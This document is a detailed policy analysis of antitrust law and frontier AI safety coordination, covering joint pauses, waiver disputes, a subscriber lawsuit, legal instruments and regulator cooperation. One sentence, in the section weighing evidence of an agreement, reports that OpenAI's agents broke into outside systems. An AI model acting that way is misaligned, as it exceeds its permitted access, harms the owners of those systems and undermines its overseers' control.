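Once a plaintiff proves an agreement, courts use one of two methods. Under the per se rule, agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, among others, are illegal whatever the reason for them. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. The choice of method largely decides the case, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. A joint pause is "in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products", writes Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.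 A court could therefore treat it as a limit on output and never consider the safety argument.

A safety justification might not succeed under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to AI laboratories because the harm would be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. The engineers could have made much the same point about bystanders, since a badly built bridge endangers everyone who crosses it. The scale of the harm is the laboratories' better argument, but no court has said that it is enough.

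In Europe, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Companies can break it without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the Commission's acting head of competition made this point about pricing algorithms in March, saying that concerted practices or an exchange of information would suffice. Article 101 also contains an exception, for agreements that meet four conditions:

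1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
4. The parties cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

European lawyers can use the exception to argue for safety agreements, since a safer model is arguably technical progress. The fourth condition is the hardest for the leading laboratories to meet, because a pause works only if nearly everyone at the frontier joins it, which leaves little competition on new models. The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts concludes that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they do not impede market entry or expansion.

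European regulators have punished an agreement that slowed down a technology. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. In 1969 the US government sued American carmakers over a similar alleged conspiracy to delay pollution controls. In both cases the complaint was that the agreement made the product worse for the public. AI laboratories could do the same by agreeing that none of them will do more than a shared safety test requires.

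### Four kinds of agreement, from low to high risk

| Agreement | Example | Likely American treatment | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Signs that a criminal group is misusing several models | Usually lawful | Adding prices, customers or product plans |
| Common tests | Two laboratories test each other's models | Rule of reason | Using the results to exclude a rival |
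| Common release conditions | No release until a model passes a shared test | Uncertain | A binding promise, or conditions that only members can meet |
| Joint limit on pace | A shared cap on training compute | Serious risk of per se illegality | Penalties for members that go faster |

Rival laboratories run the least legal risk when they exchange technical facts that do not show what they plan to sell. Even so, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about outsiders who copy their models through distillation, they were unsure how much they could lawfully tell one another. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre that wants clearer guidance, recounts this from an April 2026 Bloomberg report. Their caution seems reasonable, because distillation is both a security problem and a cheap way for challengers to catch up. The companies would probably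 be safe exchanging evidence of attacks, but if they shared a list of customers to cut off, a company on the list could accuse them of a boycott.

The June 2026 executive order offers a channel with more public oversight. It directed federal agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that volunteer, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

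**Common tests.** When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain this, though a wish to protect trade secrets could explain it equally well. A company that shares an unreleased model shows a rival what it plans to release and roughly when. The companies could remove much of that risk by having a tester they both trust pass only the safety results between them.

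**Common release conditions.** Laboratories could agree on capability checkpoints, under which a model that shows a dangerous ability must meet safety requirements before anyone develops it further or releases it. A checkpoint resembles a product standard because it sets a minimum quality, but it also resembles a limit on output because members promise not to sell a model until it meets the requirements. The details therefore matter, as the sample agreement at the end of this section shows.

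**Joint limits on pace.** The best-developed plan for a pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a dangerous-capability test stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models until somebody finds a remedy. Felstead compares three versions:

- In a voluntary version, each laboratory decides for itself whether to stop. There is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
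- In an intermediate version, each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure still stops another company's work.
- In a formal version, the laboratories promise one another to stop. This carries the greatest risk of per se illegality.

Separate contracts do not fully protect the laboratories because courts also look at what the intermediary does with the information. According to Mayer Brown, two federal appeals courts have recently made liability for pricing software depend on whether it pools competitors' private data. An auditor who told each laboratory when its rivals planned to release their models would create a similar problem.

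Felstead points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists. The economics of a pause also conflict with antitrust law. Suppose a laboratory earns $2 billion a month and would lose 5% of that, or $100 million, to competitors for each month it paused alone. If all its competitors paused too, it would lose nothing to them. The joint pause is affordable because customers have no better product to switch to, and that lack of choice is the harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

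### The dispute over a waiver

Dario Amodei asked for legal relief in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of September 12, 2026. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a verified international agreement that includes undemocratic governments. The antitrust problem arises in the second step, where, according to Holland & Knight, companies might coordinate on capability checkpoints, the amount of training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

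Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. That waiver would cover less than his plan, because it would let laboratories discuss a cap on compute, but they would need much more protection to adopt one.

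OpenAI took a different position. On September 14, Sam Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The next day Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for the three companies to get a waiver before talking.

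Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected most to combining an exemption with new regulation. Companies that ask for both "are asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", he said in remarks reported by The Indian Express. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His argument is weak against laws like SB 53, which spare most challengers the expensive duties. It is stronger against the exemption, because a few incumbents could use private talks to set conditions that others would have to meet.

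Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, shared that concern. He wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such an important technology under a waiver. Cohere competes with the companies he criticised, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome, but Cohere is also the kind of company the talks could leave out.

Two former officials thought existing law was enough. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said that it already covers "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same period, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He argued that real safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it. Their argument is convincing for a company deciding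 whether to sell an unsafe product, but less so for a laboratory that fears falling behind its rivals if it tests for longer than they do, since product law mostly applies after somebody has been hurt.

The Justice Department's tone was more receptive. Stanley Woodward, who now heads its antitrust division, also thought existing law could accommodate safety work, but he promised that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". He alluded to a 2014 policy on cybersecurity information as a precedent, according to the Mondaq law briefing that collects these statements.

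Much of the disagreement arose because people were discussing different agreements. Kanter and Lehane were right that companies can exchange warnings and discuss tests without special permission. None of these officials, past or present, said that competitors may jointly slow down. By October 7, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). That request goes much further than a waiver for conversations, which makes Ferguson's suspicion easier to understand.

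### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They seek an injunction and damages of three times their proven loss.

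*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case that relies on public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" the alleged agreement. They allege that Amodei's essay was the offer and that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind accepted it the same day. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew coordination was legally risky, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

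The plaintiffs accept that development should slow down, according to Tom's Hardware, but they want each company to answer for its own conduct. They cite a July statement in which the leading laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The laboratories presented this pressure as a reason to coordinate, but the plaintiffs use the statement as evidence that each company would have kept going if the others had not agreed to slow down.

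The public evidence of an agreement looks weak. Musk's post that "Dario is right" does not commit his company to a date, a compute limit or anything else a court could enforce. OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause training after its agents broke into outside systems. Companies generally have a right to ask the government for favourable treatment, so it would be hard to base liability on the waiver request, though a court might still admit it as evidence of what Amodei believed. The weeks of joint work that Lehane described could matter more. That work would give the plaintiffs little if the companies discussed only attacks and test methods, but it would make the case much stronger if the companies compared release schedules.

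The plaintiffs would also have to prove a loss. Suppose that 20 million Americans pay $20 a month and that a six-month slowdown makes each subscription worth 5% less:

- loss: 20 million × $20 × 6 × 0.05 = $120 million
- treble damages: 3 × $120 million = $360 million

Each defendant could be liable for the full amount. But a jury would find it very hard to establish the 5%, because it would have to estimate the value of models that nobody released. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, since a company may spend years and a lot of money defending against it. A friendly regulator offers only limited protection, because Woodward can decide that the Justice Department will not sue but cannot stop four subscribers from suing.

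### Project Glasswing and early access

Project Glasswing raises the question of who may use a dangerous model early. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general sale and gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

A seller can normally choose its customers, so Anthropic's decision to limit access is not in itself an agreement between competitors. But some partners compete with Anthropic or with one another. If they had a say in admitting new members, a rejected company could claim that its rivals had organised a boycott. A security firm in the programme could also improve its products months before a competitor outside it, even if nobody intended to exclude the competitor. Anthropic can reduce both risks by publishing its admission criteria and deciding on applications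 without its partners. Partners should also discuss only the flaws they find and the repairs, not the products they plan to build using the model.

### What the existing legal instruments protect

Only Congress can exempt companies from the Sherman Act, so no agency could have granted a complete waiver. Companies do have several narrower protections. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller argues that these leave more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

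| Instrument | What it covers | Protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A specific plan that companies submit | The Justice Department states whether it intends to sue | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Technical threat information | Both federal agencies regard properly designed sharing as unlikely to cause concern | Pace, output and release dates |
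| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Rule of reason; single damages for ventures that notify the agencies | Agreements that restrict output |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | A statutory exemption from antitrust law | Other dangers, such as biological weapons |
| Defense Production Act voluntary agreement | Joint action that officials sponsor for national defence | A legal defence, including in private suits | Needs the administration's support |

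A business review letter is the easiest option to tailor. The companies describe what they plan to do, and the Justice Department says whether it would currently challenge the plan. In 2020 the department gave a favourable letter to Avanci, a platform that licenses patents for 5G technology, partly because patent owners remained free to make their own deals outside it. ICLE uses this example to argue for similar treatment of other patent pools. By the same reasoning, AI laboratories have a better chance of a favourable letter if their plan lets each of them decide for itself when to release a model.

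The 2014 statement distinguishes technical information, such as the signature of an attack, from commercial information about prices, output or strategy. The statement works well for a warning that hackers have bypassed a model's safeguards, but it does not extend to an agreement on how long to delay the model's release.

The cooperative research statute would help laboratories that build tests together by limiting damages to the actual loss. In the example above, this would reduce the possible award from $360 million to $120 million. But the statute expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending the statute to cover restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, through a transparent process with a time limit and an opportunity for review.

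The 2015 cybersecurity law offers firmer protection because courts must apply it in private cases too. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it already covers certain safety research shared between laboratories, but because this is uncertain, he recommends an express provision for AI. The law does not allow competitors to share their future competitive plans. Congress also set it to expire in September 2025 and has since extended it only for short periods, so it is a poor basis for a lasting arrangement.

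The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the only instrument in the table that could plausibly cover a joint delay. The administration would first have to find a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. An official would then chair the companies' meetings. These are normally open to interested people and produce a full record, but the government can close them for reasons such as national security. The attorney general would consult the FTC's chairman and decide whether a less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the same purpose. Participants would have a defence against antitrust claims only for conduct within the approved agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this process to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

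That procedure addresses some of Gomez's criticism because competitors could learn what the incumbents discussed. It doesn't guarantee a fair outcome, since officials choose the sponsor and can close the meetings. President Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, which makes a finding of a direct threat unlikely for now.

Official encouragement without such a procedure does not protect companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that the officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that signatories of the White House accord of September 29 promised to meet regularly and establish safety standards. The president's approval would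 not protect them if they began discussing release dates at those meetings.

### Guidance, Congress and the terms of safety talks

The Justice Department and the FTC are preparing new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) confirmed in July. The agencies issued the last set in 2000 and withdrew it in December 2024 without a replacement. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

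ICLE wants the agencies to bring back a safe harbour for collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%, and to add one of up to 25% for joint research, as in the EU. These limits would mainly help challengers. Three developers with 5% of the market each could cooperate under either limit, while the leading laboratories would probably exceed both. Even a small combined share would not protect an agreement to pause development, because the old safe harbour excluded agreements that are illegal per se and ICLE wants to keep that exclusion. ICLE also recommends favourable treatment for safety standards that remain open and non-discriminatory, which would be more useful to the leading laboratories.

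Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, revealed on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. Press coverage linked the effort to Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The exemption had not become law when the *Buist* plaintiffs filed their complaint on September 18.

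In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most members of its panel of antitrust experts opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance or quick business review letters would help. One panellist warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another did not want agencies to balance safety against competition, because they lack the expertise and would soon face demands to weigh other social goals. That objection applies to a joint slowdown, but agencies can explain how to exchange a virus signature without balancing safety against competition.

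Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. They favour structured safety talks until Washington provides "real leadership". The briefing on Mondaq recommends that companies in such talks define the project narrowly, exchange little commercial information, keep making their own decisions, set rules for participation and governance, and check whether the project could exclude competitors. An independent chair with a written agenda could enforce most of these conditions and end a discussion that moved from test methods to launch dates.

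### A sample agreement, with and without safeguards

Suppose three incumbents agree that none of them will release a new model until it passes a shared test of whether it helps beginners make a biological weapon. An outside testing company runs the test. The agreement could take either of these forms:

| Term | Closed version | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test | The three members, in private | An independent body, after public comment |
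| Who can take it | Members first | Any developer, for the same fee and in the same queue |
| What members learn about one another | Results and planned release dates | Pass or fail, published at release |
| What happens after a failure | All members stop work on similar models | Only the developer that failed must wait |
| Treatment of models without a pass | Members' cloud services refuse to host them | Members take no joint action against outsiders |
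| Stricter safety measures | Not without the others' consent | Always allowed |
| Duration | Indefinite | 12 months, then review |

Under the closed version, members restrict their output, learn one another's plans and jointly exclude outsiders, which is nearly everything antitrust authorities object to. The clause on stricter measures amounts to the same offence the carmakers committed. An American court could well apply the per se rule, and the agreement would almost certainly fail the third and fourth European conditions.

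The agreement could also put a challenger out of business even if its text never mentions competition. Suppose the testing company can test one model a month and the three members each plan four releases a year, which fills all 12 places. Suppose also that a challenger needs a test before a major cloud provider will host its model. If it has enough cash for eight months without revenue, like the one in the earlier example on release approval, it would go bankrupt while waiting. If the testing company doubled its capacity and kept a single queue, members would use half the places and the challenger could usually get a test within a month or two.

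The open version gives the members a reasonable argument that the rule of reason should apply. They can present the test as a product standard that helps customers compare safety and lets an unknown developer prove that its model is as safe as an incumbent's. A court can consider these benefits after *Professional Engineers* because they are benefits to competition. In Europe, open access and the freedom to do more than the test requires would help the members meet the third and fourth conditions.

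But three of the largest sellers would still have promised one another not to sell, and a court could regard that as a limit on output. They could reduce the legal risk by dropping the mutual promise and each announcing its own policy of waiting for a pass. The arrangement would then rely on goodwill. If a new model adds $100 million a month in revenue, a laboratory that skips a two-month wait gains $200 million, and probably more if it also wins its rivals' customers.

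For the binding version, a business review letter would prevent a federal lawsuit only while the department kept to its position. The cooperative research statute excludes restrictions on output, and the 2015 law does not cover biological weapons. The laboratories would therefore need a Defense Production Act agreement, a new exemption or, better, a law that required the test. Felstead points out that if Congress required every covered developer to pass the test before release, compliance would not be a conspiracy. The incumbents would also not have to negotiate with one another. American protection would not bind the European Commission, so companies selling in Europe would still have to satisfy Article 101.

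Safeguards for non-members also do little for customers if the test is so strict that no model can pass. The three incumbents could then keep selling their old models for a year without fear of a better one from any other member. The review after 12 months limits that harm, and a challenger that can release freely limits it further. But that challenger could also release a model that had failed the test, so a private agreement cannot protect the public from developers that refuse to join it.

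## How safety regulators and competition authorities can work together

A compulsory safety test needs a safety regulator to enforce it, and the regulator's decisions will affect competition. The regulator may find evidence that an incumbent is using its market power against rivals, or approve a security measure that shuts those rivals out of the market. A competition authority can undermine safety by ordering a laboratory to open its model to competitors that cannot protect it. Each body has information the other needs, and governments can help them work together in four ways.

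| Level | Safety regulator | Competition authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on information | Gives findings; gets little in return | Gets evidence it may have had no power to request | Article 74(2) of the EU's AI Act |
| Formal consultation | Gives a prompt expert answer; gets respect for its decisions | Gives up some speed and freedom; gets a reliable reading of the safety rules | *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* |
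| Joint guidance | Gives up sole control over how it explains its rules; gets fewer conflicts later | The same | EU guidelines on data protection and digital markets |
| A binding say | Gives up the power to decide alone; gets a decision that is harder to attack as anticompetitive | Gets power to block or attach conditions; shares the blame if something goes wrong | American nuclear licensing, 1970 to 2005 |

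### Annual reports under Article 74(2)

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the AI Act's rules on AI systems, must report each year to the Commission and their national competition authorities anything they have found that may be "of potential interest" to competition law. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, an online copy of the amended text, they can also examine the documentation and training data of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring. They can see its source code if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. A competition authority normally has to suspect a breach before it can demand such material, so a safety report could lead it to open a case it would otherwise have missed.

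The weakness is that annual reports can arrive late. If an authority reports every January, competition officials will not learn until January 2028 about a problem it found in February 2027. Early proposals for the Act required reports "without delay", and the same article still uses those words for information that national bank supervisors should send to the European Central Bank.

The reporting duty in Article 74(2) also does not cover most frontier models. It applies only to national authorities, and the European Commission explains that its own AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office and the competition directorate are both part of the Commission and can talk to each other, but Article 74(2) does not require them to.

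A country can avoid the need for coordination by giving one body both safety and competition enforcement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act* notes that member states may appoint their competition authority to enforce the Act. Formal agreements between separate authorities are harder to find. Germany's competition act comes close by letting the cartel office and regulatory authorities exchange whatever they need for their work, including trade secrets. In *Market surveillance*, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency that checks AI systems in Germany, promises to work closely with other national authorities, but there is no sign of a written agreement with the cartel office on AI.

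### The duty to consult after *Meta*

In 2019 the German cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining data from other websites and apps with users' accounts unless the users agreed. It called Facebook's terms an abuse of dominance, partly because they conflicted with data protection law, which other authorities enforce. Before deciding, it contacted three of those authorities, in Germany and Ireland, and none objected or was investigating the same conduct.

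Facebook's owner, Meta, argued that the cartel office had gone beyond its powers. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority may decide whether a company has broken data protection law if it needs to do so to establish an abuse. The ruling, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) by the EU's fundamental rights agency, also requires cooperation, which works like this:

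1. The competition authority checks whether the other authority or the Court has already ruled on the conduct. It cannot contradict such a decision, but it can draw its own conclusions about competition.
2. It must consult if the decision is unclear, if the other authority is investigating, or if it suspects a violation that nobody has examined.
3. The other authority must answer within a reasonable time.
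4. If the other authority does not answer or does not object, the competition authority can continue.

The Court found no specific rules on cooperation between these authorities, so it relied on the general duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties. An AI safety authority would probably owe and receive the same cooperation, although the Court has not said so. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a commentary in the journal European Papers, suggests that the Court's reasoning could extend to the European Commission.

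The ruling does not settle whether a safety authority must consult the competition authority before approving a measure that harms rivals, which is the more likely problem in frontier AI. It also does not specify how many days count as "a reasonable time". A frontier AI law should set a deadline, because a challenger with eight months of cash needs one.

Under the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, the Federal Communications Commission had to consult the attorney general before it let a regional telephone company enter the long-distance market. It had to give the attorney general's evaluation "substantial weight" but still made the decision itself.

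### Joint guidance in Brussels and London

In October 2025 the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) endorsed guidelines on how data protection law fits with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* (2025) describes them as the two bodies' first joint guidelines. Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026. Joint guidelines give companies that must obey both laws a single interpretation to work from. But both laws were already in force, and the final text may come more than a year after the endorsement.

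The high-level group for the Digital Markets Act has moved more slowly on AI. It has 30 representatives from European bodies of regulators in telecoms, data protection and other fields, according to Wiggin's *European High Level Group on the Digital Markets Act adopts statement*. It issued its first statement on AI in May 2024. In December 2025 it endorsed its own *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, which describes how the EU's laws interact. It also told its AI sub-group to keep working on effective cooperation (European Commission, 2025). In March 2026 members shared updates on enforcement involving AI and cloud computing.

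After two years, the group had produced a statement, a map and a mandate for more talks. It advises but does not decide cases. Agence Europe's *DMA expert group calls for clarification on areas of friction* reports that the group wants clarification on how far the Digital Markets Act covers AI services. Until the Commission settles that, a laboratory that owns no dominant platform may fall outside the group's main subject.

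Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has had more contact with companies. The competition, data protection and communications regulators founded it in 2020, and the financial regulator joined in 2021. In 2022 it published papers on the harms of algorithms and on how to audit them. In April 2024 it opened the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that gave free informal advice to innovators whose questions involved at least two of the four regulators. This helps small companies that cannot pay four sets of lawyers. But the advice did not bind the regulators, and the forum has no powers of its own. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, is not a member, so the forum has no obvious way to get the country's main evidence on catastrophic risk.

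### What a binding say did in nuclear licensing

American nuclear law once gave a safety regulator a duty to protect competition. From 1970, applicants for a licence to build a commercial nuclear plant had to undergo an antitrust review. The attorney general had up to 180 days to advise whether the plant would create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws. The nuclear regulator could then refuse the licence or attach conditions. For example, it required Alabama Power to offer a rural electric cooperative a share in its Farley plant, and a federal appeals court upheld the condition in 1982.

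The antitrust review once required for US nuclear plant licences is the closest precedent for a frontier AI licence that keeps the market open, because it gave small utilities access to a technology they could not build alone. It also made licensing slower and more expensive, and it overlapped with other agencies' work. Congress abolished the review for new applications in 2005.

For AI, the order of the reviews would matter most. A six-month safety review followed by a 180-day competition review would take a year, four months longer than the challenger in the earlier example could survive without revenue, so the two authorities would have to work at the same time. It would be simpler to give the competition authority a binding say only over decisions that limit other companies' access to a model, and not over ordinary release approval, where the main threat to competition is delay.

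### Antitrust enforcers in American frontier laws

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois give antitrust enforcers no role of their own. In all three states the attorney general enforces both the frontier law and state antitrust law, so one office could consider safety and competition together, though none of the frontier laws requires it to. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets. A competition enforcer could receive a report that way, but a description of a cyberattack is unlikely to contain much about how a company treats its rivals.

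The FTC, which handles both consumer protection and competition, shows what a combined agency does in practice. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The investigation had begun in the summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). In mid-October, the agency confirmed that it had sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

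The FTC also confirmed that on October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) adds that people at other AI companies received similar demands, though the FTC would not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. By November 4, the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

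Other details come from unnamed sources. According to Axios, as relayed by Infobae, the subpoenas run to more than 50 pages for each company and request documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the investigation also includes METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents. If outside evaluators come to expect government demands for their files, they may want more legal protection before they accept such work.

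Nothing confirmed so far makes the FTC's probe of Anthropic and OpenAI a competition case. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, contrasts it with the agency's 2024 study of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, which did concern competition. In August the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and saw greater risks in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He might therefore show little concern if a safety regulator consulted him about an AI lab's treatment of its rivals.

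### How a safety statute can weaken antitrust law

A detailed federal safety law could weaken antitrust enforcement even if Congress did not intend it. Courts can hold that the safety law displaces antitrust law altogether, or leave antitrust law in force but read it more narrowly.

The leading case on when regulation displaces antitrust law is *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). Sixty investors accused ten banks of conspiring to make buyers of newly issued shares pay extra commissions and buy more shares later. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because securities law was "clearly incompatible" with an antitrust claim. The Court considered whether the securities regulator had authority over the conduct, whether it used that authority, whether the two bodies of law might impose conflicting requirements, and whether the conduct was central to what securities law regulates. It also worried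 that juries without financial expertise would punish lawful conduct by mistake.

A federal law on frontier models could meet all four conditions within a few years. Suppose the law lets a regulator supervise who gets access to dangerous models, the regulator uses that power, and a rival that has lost access sues the laboratory for monopolisation. The laboratory would argue that a jury might punish it for a restriction the regulator wanted. State laws pose less of this risk because a state cannot repeal federal antitrust law. A state can protect anticompetitive conduct only if it clearly authorises and actively supervises that conduct, which laws like SB 53 do not appear to do.

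Congress can keep a safety statute from displacing antitrust law by including an antitrust savings clause, which says that the statute leaves competition law fully in force. The clause should mention antitrust explicitly, because general language did not save the investors' antitrust claim in *Credit Suisse*. The securities acts preserved other legal rights and remedies in general terms, and Justice Thomas dissented on that basis.

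*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) shows why even an explicit clause preserving antitrust law is not enough. The Telecommunications Act required Verizon to share its local network with competitors and provided that nothing in it should "modify, impair, or supersede" the antitrust laws. A law firm that was an AT&T customer accused Verizon of handling rivals' orders badly to drive customers away from them. Verizon had already paid $13 million after regulators investigated the same failures.

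The Supreme Court agreed that the clause kept antitrust law in force, but it held that the clause did not create new antitrust claims. Existing law seldom requires a company to help its rivals. The Court also reasoned that an antitrust suit adds little where a regulator already watches for the same harm. A savings clause therefore cures some problems and not others:

| Problem | Does an explicit savings clause cure it? |
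|---|---|
| A court holds that the safety law displaces antitrust law | Yes |
| A court treats the regulator's presence as a reason not to expand antitrust duties | No |
| Existing antitrust law does not require the company to deal with rivals | No |
| The company persuaded the regulator to adopt a rule that hurts rivals | No, since antitrust law generally protects lobbying |
| Antitrust officials never hear about the conduct | No |

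Congress could deal with the second problem in the table by adding a sentence telling courts not to treat the safety law as a reason to narrow antitrust claims. To deal with the third, it would have to write a duty into the statute, for example that a developer must offer its model to rivals on the same security terms as everyone else. A serious objection to such a duty is that a developer that fears treble damages may hesitate to cut off a customer who really is dangerous, so the duty needs an exception for urgent threats.

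European courts are less inclined to let regulation override competition law. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on a Slovak subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom that, much like Verizon, had to share its network under telecoms rules. The Court held that because this duty already existed, the Commission did not need to prove that the network was indispensable to rivals. Regulation therefore made the Commission's case easier, whereas it had made the American case harder.

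### Secrets, mandates, staff and political control

Developers will tell a safety regulator less if they expect it to pass everything to antitrust investigators. Blocking all information sharing would protect developers' candour but leave competition officials uninformed. A narrower rule could let the safety regulator report how a company treats its rivals but withhold what the company has admitted about its own accidents. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the Act's confidentiality duties cover everything the authorities obtain, and Germany lets its authorities exchange information only as far as they need it.

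A safety regulator may find three well-guarded laboratories easier to supervise than 30, while a competition authority would prefer to have 30. Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, points out that the AI Act bases intervention on risk rather than market power, so its enforcers have little reason to consider market concentration.

The Department of Justice's *Promoting Competition in AI* summarises a 2024 workshop at which David George of the investment firm a16z said that new agencies favour large companies. He accused those companies of steering regulatory debates towards "safety-ism". His firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in the question. At the same event, Karen Croxson of Britain's competition authority urged agencies to work together and learn the technology.

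Consultation also takes up the time of scarce specialists. The federal testing centre's $10 million budget would pay for about 25 of them. If each consultation occupied two specialists for three weeks, 40 consultations a year would take 240 person-weeks, or the full time of five people, a fifth of the staff. This is another reason to consult only on decisions that restrict access.

Political control may be the hardest obstacle to remove. On October 4, President Trump made Ferguson one of the four leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Its task is to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has also told AI laboratories to report incidents. One official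 therefore investigates the laboratories, helps promote their industry and helps lead the body that asks for their incident reports.

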